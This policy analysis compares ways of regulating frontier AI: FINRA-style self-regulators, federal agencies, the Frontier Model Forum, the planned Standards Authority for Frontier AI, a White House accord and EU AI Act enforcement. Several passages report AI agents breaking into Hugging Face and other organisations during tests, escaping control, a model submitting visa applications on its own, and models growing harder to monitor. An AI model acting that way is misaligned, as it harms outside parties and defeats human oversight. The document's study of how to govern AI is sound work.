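Companies can also influence which dangers a regulator considers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google's FARO would deal mainly with cyberattacks and weapons, while existing law, with some amendments, would cover chatbots, jobs and privacy. A narrow remit makes it easier for a new body to become competent, but this one would leave most of the harms that ordinary users notice outside the regulator's remit.

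### The SEC or someone else

The SEC has unmatched experience supervising self-regulators. Kahn's legal reason for choosing it is that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to an SRO and oversee it. That overstates how unusual the SEC's authority is, since the CFTC supervises the National Futures Association and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

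Thomas objects that the SEC has neither the technical staff nor the security clearances to judge whether a model could help design a virus. A supervisor without that knowledge would have to rely on the SRO's judgment on most questions, and its power to reject a rule would have little effect. The SEC also supervises FINRA, but for that work it has staff who understand brokerage. OpenAI and Anthropic are also still private companies, and press reports do not make clear what role the SEC is meant to have in overseeing them.

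Thomas would instead take CAISI's testing and coordination work out of NIST and turn it into a regulator inside the Commerce Department. CAISI has the relevant expertise but has not been stable. The administration withdrew its original choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the man who took the job left within months. Thomas acknowledges that the party in power will shape any supervisor's attitude, so he relies on the SRO's board for independence.

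The Cato Institute doubts that one body should write standards, investigate, judge and punish, whoever supervises it. Such a body would attract ever closer federal control, as FINRA did, until it was no longer faster than a government agency. Cato proposes several private evaluators instead, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. An evaluator for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests.

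This would put biological tests under people who understand biology. A model built for one purpose could also skip tests unrelated to that purpose. However, the models that prompted these plans are general, and a single model can write exploits and answer questions about pathogens. Its developer would need approval from several bodies, and a danger such as a model evading its operators' control might fall outside all of their subjects. Cato also warns that developers could look for the most lenient evaluator.

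### The case for a federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that the federal government should regulate frontier models but wants a public agency to do it. In a June essay he proposed an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to TechCentral, the new agency would have statutory power to block unsafe models.

Such an agency would not need a voluntary phase. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but told Kahn's readers that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, points out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because firms or countries that ignored them faced real consequences. An agency would also avoid the conflict of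 interest in governing one's own customers and, unlike FINRA, would be subject to public records requests.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency everything he wants from an SRO, including industry funding, high salaries and quick procedures, but he argues that it never has. Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, and it seldom exempts an agency from the ordinary rules for making regulations. He adds that the president could not dismiss the board of a private SRO, but can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

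The events of 2026 support part of each argument. The worry about political control is well founded, because an agency's head can lose the job over a past employer, and officials shut down two models without any published standard. But the officials used a government power that no SRO could remove. A private board would protect the people who write the tests but do little for a company that the administration wanted to stop. Amodei's agency would at least have statutory criteria that a company could cite in court.

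An SRO is politically easier to propose than the agency under this administration. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the regulator that approves medicines. But a Congress with different priorities could prefer Cantwell's approach.

### How much power a private body may hold

An AI self-regulator that can block a product would have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on handing public power to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission approved or changed them. A private body may therefore help to regulate as long as public officials have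 the final say.

Alpine Securities used this doctrine to fight its expulsion from FINRA. FINRA had accused the firm of violating an earlier order and started an expedited proceeding that could expel it before the SEC reviewed the case. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that expulsion without prior SEC review probably gave a private body too much power. The court let FINRA continue the proceeding but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

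This preliminary ruling covered one penalty and left the rest of FINRA's system in place. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

The litigation over horseracing concerned rules as well as penalties. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce safety and anti-doping rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite the rules.

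In 2024 the same court accepted the revised rule-making system but rejected the enforcement system, under which the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC became involved. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 decision and one of the rulings in the authority's favour, and told the lower courts to reconsider them in light of a new judgment on delegation.

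Thomas's design takes account of these disputes. The supervisor must approve every rule, can write its own, and can enforce the rules directly against a developer. His July decision to leave major suspensions to the supervisor fits the Alpine ruling better than his April plan, in which the SRO could suspend a model itself. The block before release is a harder question, because a developer that fails the SRO's tests cannot deploy its model and may have to wait for a hearing and an appeal before any public official considers the matter. For a small company with one important product, the delay could do as much damage as an expulsion.

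Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, believes that no amount of supervision would be enough. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) relies on the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which governs how officials with executive power obtain their posts. Morgan argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law but that no one has appointed them in the way the clause requires. His organisation has made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If a court agreed, its ruling would invalidate FINRA and any AI body that copied it, a far broader result than Alpine won in 2024.

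Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law takes a position between Thomas and Morgan. He thinks there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because government has too little AI expertise and moves too slowly, and because other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. But in the abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he calls the argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

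Some tasks face lower barriers than others. Under the Cato Institute's recommended division of work, private bodies could research, write and run tests, and issue provisional certificates. A federal agency would either decide itself whether to demand a company's records, fine it or suspend its model, or promptly review the private body's decision before it took effect. A voluntary body could begin the private tasks without much legal risk. The agency would still need enough testers of its own to judge a disputed suspension within days, but the government's shortage of testers is one of the main reasons for proposing a private body.

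## The AI companies' own bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

AI companies can write and share safety tests without a new law, and the largest ones already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum. In July 2026, three of the Forum's members began meeting to plan a stricter body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted federal oversight, but continued without it when the White House's draft order stalled. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. A company can leave any of these arrangements without losing the right to train models, and antitrust law restricts how its competitors can respond.

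### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is funded by its members, and the founders opened membership to companies that build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and agree to support the Forum's work. They planned an executive board to run it and an advisory board of people from a wider range of backgrounds. No public agency reviews the Forum's guidance, whereas the SEC must approve FINRA's rules.

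Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is written advice. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from between October 2023 and July 2026. They explain, for example, how to measure the computing used in training, what a company's safety framework should contain and how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One brief from February 2026 is about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Members have both commercial and safety reasons to stop this. The Forum also answers government consultations, and in June 2026 it testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. A linked fund pays for outside safety research.

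### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of this information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and tampered training data. The second is threats, which are attempts to steal or manipulate models, including who is behind them and what methods they use. The third is capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a chemical weapon, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or acting without human control.

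Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. Recipients may use what they learn only for purposes the agreement allows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine of these, including better safeguards, safety tests and incident response plans.

If OpenAI discovers that a prompt written as a film script gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can send the prompt to the other members through the Forum. Anthropic can then add the prompt to its safety tests and train Claude to refuse it, but may not use it to make Claude better at writing film scripts. The agreement does not require OpenAI to share the prompt, so it could withhold it, perhaps because its own model gave the most detailed answer.

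In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

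The update gives no numbers. A list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could safely publish how many reports each member sent and how quickly the others fixed the problem. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or some mainly receive what the others send.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports to the government. It argues in the May 2026 brief that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, because lawyers who expect a regulator to read every message will advise engineers to write fewer. INPO, the nuclear operators' self-regulator, also keeps its evaluations confidential, but it must ensure that the public regulator learns of reportable defects. The Forum's published description of its agreement includes no such duty, though members still have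 their own reporting duties under state law.

Sharing among members also leaves out many who need a warning. In July 2026, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code and was not a member of the Forum. Five competitors might have learned from OpenAI's account of how its agents escaped, but any company connected to the internet could be the next target.

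### Six members with different duties

The Forum's members all build advanced models, but their legal duties differ. The table compares the members under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the strictest tier of California's SB 53, and the European and British rules for critical suppliers to banks.

| Member | Signed the EU code by August 2025 | Large developer under SB 53 | Critical supplier to banks |
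|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | If its own models pass the computing threshold | EU and UK, for its cloud |
| Anthropic | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Almost certainly | EU and UK, for Google's cloud |
| Meta | No | Almost certainly | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | If its own models pass the computing threshold | EU and UK, for its cloud |
| OpenAI | Yes | Almost certainly | No |

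The SB 53 column is partly inferred. All six companies, or their parent groups, earn far more than $500 million a year, but developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model. The inference is less certain for Amazon and Microsoft because the law applies only to the company that trains a model, and both also sell access to other companies' models. New York's registration requirement should make it easier to check which companies that state's law covers.

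A new Forum rule would therefore burden some members more than others. For example, a company that already publishes a safety framework for California would have little extra to do if the rule required one. Meta might object more strongly to a rule that copied the European code it refused to sign, although it must still comply with the EU's AI law. The bank supervisors can question the corporate groups of three of the six members, but only about services to financial firms.

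INPO's members all need a licence to run a reactor, so a threat from the nuclear regulator affects every one of them. No single authority has that kind of power over the Forum's members.

### A member that ignores the Forum's guidance

The Forum's agreement, progress update and brief do not describe any inspections, fines or suspensions. Even if the Forum's internal rules allow it to expel a member, that company could go on training and selling models. It would lose the other members' warnings about jailbreaks and thieves, which could hurt a company with a small security team but would probably be tolerable for Google or Microsoft.

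A careless member could also face informal pressure. Other members might send it fewer reports, or their engineers might complain to its engineers. But sending fewer reports would make its models less safe, and every member would suffer if one of those models caused a disaster.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, more than a year after the Forum published advice on safety frameworks. The Forum's list of publications up to the end of July includes no title about the decision. The change may have been consistent with the advice, but a member that did depart from it would have little reason to fear the Forum's response.

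### The plan for a Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body that does more than give advice. According to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), they held several working-group meetings between July and mid-September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would welcome a federal framework, but that the main laboratories had to form a standards body even without government support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that the three companies were working together on an idea that began with Demis Hassabis's July proposal.

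On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the plan as saying that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer summary in Chinese by 李, describes four tasks. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have made, and certify the organisations and individuals that audit developers.

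The third task could make the biggest difference to existing promises. A developer that has promised to test for "dangerous capabilities" can currently choose the tests, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. If SAFA defined these in advance, outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its promise. Such definitions would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, unless SAFA also had a rule against withdrawing promises.

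The group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre already does some of this work, and some members wanted to supplement its testing because they thought it lacked resources. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) supports their concern. In November the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. SAFA could probably afford more testers, but they would work for a body set up by the companies they were testing.

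Membership was also undecided. According to 李, the group did not expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models reached capability benchmarks set by SAFA. Meta is already a member of the Forum, so SAFA could begin with a narrower membership than the Forum has.

The list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group had not approached everyone on the list. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advised the Commerce Department's centre. He knows a lot about testing models, but he would need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

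Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies based their plan for the authority (SAFA) on FINRA, but that its enforcement powers were not set out. Without a statute, SAFA would lack the compulsory membership and public supervision that make FINRA hard to ignore. A developer that disliked one of SAFA's rules could presumably resign and release its model anyway.

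By early December 2026, no reliable source had reported that SAFA had launched. Claims of a launch in October came from an unreliable news aggregator. In mid-November, OpenAI said there were still no standards for embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work inside a developer (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This suggests that SAFA had not yet done much of the work its founders planned for it, but it doesn't prove that they had failed to set it up, since a new body might exist for months before publishing a standard.

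### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect. He later told CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everyone, according to Le360. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also warned of a cartel and told each company to slow down on its own if it thought that was necessary.

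Cohere competes with the three founders for business customers, so Gomez has his own interest in keeping their rules weak. But a competitor is also well placed to notice when a rule would shut it out. A test might require a special laboratory that only the largest companies can afford, or an auditor might charge a flat fee of several million dollars. Either expense would take up a larger share of Cohere's revenue than of Google's, even if the rules treated both companies the same.

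The accusation does not fit SAFA's early plan very well, because the first evaluations would mainly burden the founders. The risk grows if customers or governments start to require SAFA's approval. A bank that bought only approved models could exclude Cohere, even if Cohere never joined SAFA, based on a test the founders would have designed. SAFA could reduce this risk by giving smaller developers and customers votes on its standards, publishing the reasons for each requirement and basing fees on revenue.

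Gomez's argument is about who governs the industry, and it is not evidence that less regulation would be safer. Senator Bernie Sanders objected to the same plan because he wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. A public agency could meet both objections, though Cohere might not like its rules any better.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. Nvidia and xAI are not members of the Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign.

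The accord describes four layers of control at each company, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Technical staff monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure it does not break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems get fixed.

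Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not name a common auditor or a method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which overlaps with the work of both the Forum and SAFA.

The accord's original text had no deadlines. *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the companies, points out that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and that the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The post argues that the accord mainly helps them if Congress later makes it law, because they would already comply while smaller competitors would have to build everything from scratch.

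Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force's first "action" followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. CNA lists the dates they agreed.

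| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls against models entering other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance with the accord |

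The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the company still chooses the auditor and decides how much the auditor can see. OpenAI's embedded assessors show how much that access can vary. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced assessors from four organisations, each with its own subject. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

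OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects their access to deepen. Companies have good reasons to restrict some information, including customers' privacy and the security of model weights. Yet an auditor who talks only to approved employees may miss a problem that others have noticed. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, engineers working beside the operators on every shift exposed failings that visiting inspectors had not uncovered. If SAFA wrote a standard for auditors, it could usefully start by setting minimum access to staff and records.

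The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no enforcement mechanism. A company that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December may still face bad publicity and pressure from the White House.

Other laws could still apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company could violate it by falsely telling customers it had passed an audit. The case against a company that only missed a target it "should" meet would be much weaker. On 30 September, the FTC also disclosed a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It planned to demand documents and executives' testimony, using powers that do not come from the accord.

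### Cutting off a firm that breaks the rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually agree on a technical standard if it makes products safer or easier to use together. They take a greater legal risk when they jointly refuse to deal with a company that does not follow the standard.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court considered such a refusal by a self-regulator. Harold Silver ran two Texas securities firms that did not belong to the Exchange and relied on private telephone lines to its members to get prices and trade quickly. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines and would not tell Silver why.

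The Court said that this would normally be an illegal group boycott. The Exchange replied that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to regulate its members, including their dealings with outsiders. The Court accepted that this duty could excuse some collective action, but only as far as necessary to make the Act work. The Exchange lost because nothing in the Act required it to deny Silver notice of the charges, an explanation and a chance to reply.

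The exchanges received more protection in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975). They had fixed brokers' commissions, which would ordinarily be a clear antitrust violation. The Court held that they were immune because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those commissions. A federally supervised AI regulator might receive similar protection for decisions that its supervisor could review.

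SAFA would have no statute of this kind. A fair hearing would still be sensible, but it would not make an otherwise illegal boycott legal. However, the courts have become less suspicious of private groups since 1963. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply dealer without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing did not decide the case. Courts should automatically condemn such an expulsion only in limited circumstances, such as when the group has market power or controls something businesses need to compete. Otherwise, they weigh the expulsion's benefits against its harm to competition.

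SAFA could therefore probably expel a developer that refused to be tested, as long as the developer could still sell its models. The legal position would change if SAFA's members also agreed to deny the developer something essential. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. For an AI developer, the equivalent of gas might be computing power, which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell. A similar boycott makes futures firms join their self-regulator, but it operates under a federal statute and a public supervisor.

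### Who writes the standard

Standard-setting can break antitrust law even if nobody organises a boycott. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies wanted to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of an influential private safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies and rejected its claim that it had merely been lobbying governments, many of which adopted the code as law. The Court stressed that private standard-setting needs procedures that keep companies with an economic interest from biasing the result.

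This decision supports part of Gomez's complaint. If the founders wrote a test that open-weight models could not pass, they would need technical evidence to justify it, particularly if most of those models came from competitors. The body itself could also have to pay damages. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards association liable after volunteers connected with a competitor used its name to suggest that a company's boiler safety device was dangerous.

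A 2004 US law allows a standards body that notifies the authorities of its work to limit its antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that plaintiffs usually receive. The body's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Private meetings of three companies would be unlikely to qualify, but SAFA could be designed to do so. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

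### Agreeing to slow down

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capabilities until researchers could better understand and monitor them. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, one of his measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. Developers would promise not to go below a certain score until they reached an agreed safety milestone. Altman said he hoped the field could agree to common limits.

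An agreement to limit capability is legally riskier than a common test. With a common test, the companies still compete to build a good model and pass quickly, provided each can release its model as soon as it passes. A limit on capability stops them from competing on the quality that customers pay for most. A court might treat the limit as a safety standard, since it would end once a technical milestone was reached, or as an agreement to restrict output.

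The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not escape the law by showing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who say that a race between them is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

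The companies could argue that their case is different because the engineers suppressed price competition in general, whereas a limit on capability would address a specific danger in the product. Their chances would be better with stronger evidence of that danger and a shorter delay. But they would have to act before knowing how a court would rule, and customers and competitors, as well as the government, can sue. Each company could instead slow down alone, as Sacks suggested. That would be legal, but its rivals could then overtake it.

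Encouragement from officials would not solve the problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued in their defence that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval could not give them immunity without authority from Congress. The same would be true if the signatories used meetings held under the White House accord to agree to delay models. The FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Its chairman, who helps lead the task force, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors, according to *Incumbent Advantage*.

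### Do the companies need an exemption?

The Forum says it can share information under existing law, and that its procedures protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. This is credible because the list of subjects and permitted uses is narrow, and companies have little need to discuss prices or release dates when they exchange jailbreaks.

The published accounts of SAFA do not mention a request for an exemption. The Forum has operated since 2023 without a law to establish it, so Le360 goes too far in stating that even a body set up by the industry alone would need one, partly to protect it against accusations of collusion. SAFA could probably also publish tests, certify auditors and collect incident reports without such a law, as long as its procedures were fair and each company remained free to decide when to release its models.

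Without help from Congress, the founders would take a serious legal risk if they agreed on a pause or cut off a developer that refused to join one. They could first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter might reassure them about a common test, but a company like Cohere could still sue.

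## The European code of practice and California's licensed verifiers

A developer that leaves the Frontier Model Forum no longer has to follow its rules. The European Union also has a voluntary code for AI developers, but it is backed by a law, the AI Act, which applies whether or not a developer signs the code. California has decided to approve the private organisations that check AI models, but developers do not have to use these organisations.

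### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks". These include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

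The code describes practical ways to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Academics, developers, businesses that use the models and civil society groups also took part, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed that developers could use it to show compliance with the Act.

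The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for describing a model. The safety and security chapter matters only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including the French developer Mistral and every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta. Cohere had also signed; its chief executive objects to rules written by competitors, but independent experts wrote the code.

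Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta did not sign the code, and no leading Chinese developer was on the September list.

### What a signature changes

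A developer that signs the code can point to it as evidence that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then focuses on checking whether the developer follows the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

A developer that does not sign the code must describe its own measures to the Commission's AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. For example, it could submit a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the developer works. A developer that signs only some chapters, as xAI did, must provide its own evidence on the subjects covered by the others.

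Japan treats crypto exchanges outside the industry association similarly, but it requires their rules to be equivalent to the association's. In the EU, a non-signatory must comply with the Act, and the code is only a convenient comparison. Meta could use a safety test that the code does not mention if it can show that the test does what the Act requires.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to Bertuzzi. Companies that refuse face more paperwork and probably more questions, but refusing is not a violation, and signatories and non-signatories have the same legal duties.

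Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version. A developer that rejected a stricter version would have to prove its compliance in another way.

### Inspections and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that developers based outside the EU need a representative inside it, and that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request or an evaluation.

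The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Commission can impose much less. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

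### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the AI Office asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

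Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Persoenlich.com's *KI-Angriffe*. So the Commission has already questioned both signatories and non-signatories.

Lawyers describe the legal force of the first requests differently. Mondaq calls them binding, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it replies and misleads the Commission. Virkkunen described the requests to Chinese companies as binding, and a recipient that didn't reply would be taking a considerable risk.

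The most serious inquiry concerns security tests in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic models attacked three other organisations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in the autumn how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

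On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no fines under these rules.

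The case may be difficult because the Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such a model. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act could regulate models on sale strictly but leave a gap for those still in the laboratory, where these escapes began.

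The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI, who said that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had asked many questions but had not opened formal proceedings. That is not unusually slow for a complex investigation, but the larger powers remain untested.

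### Leaving the code but not the law

A developer that wanted to cut its safety testing would gain little by withdrawing from the code. In the earlier example of two competing developers, A could avoid a fine of 5 by resigning from the body that imposed it. Under the AI Act, the Commission could still fine A after it withdrew. B would face the same fine even if it had never signed the code, so A would have less reason to fear being overtaken by a less careful competitor.

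The Act does not reach every developer. A company that keeps its models out of the EU has little to fear from the Commission, and a fine may be hard to collect from a company with no European assets. If that company has customers in Europe, losing access to the market is a more credible threat.

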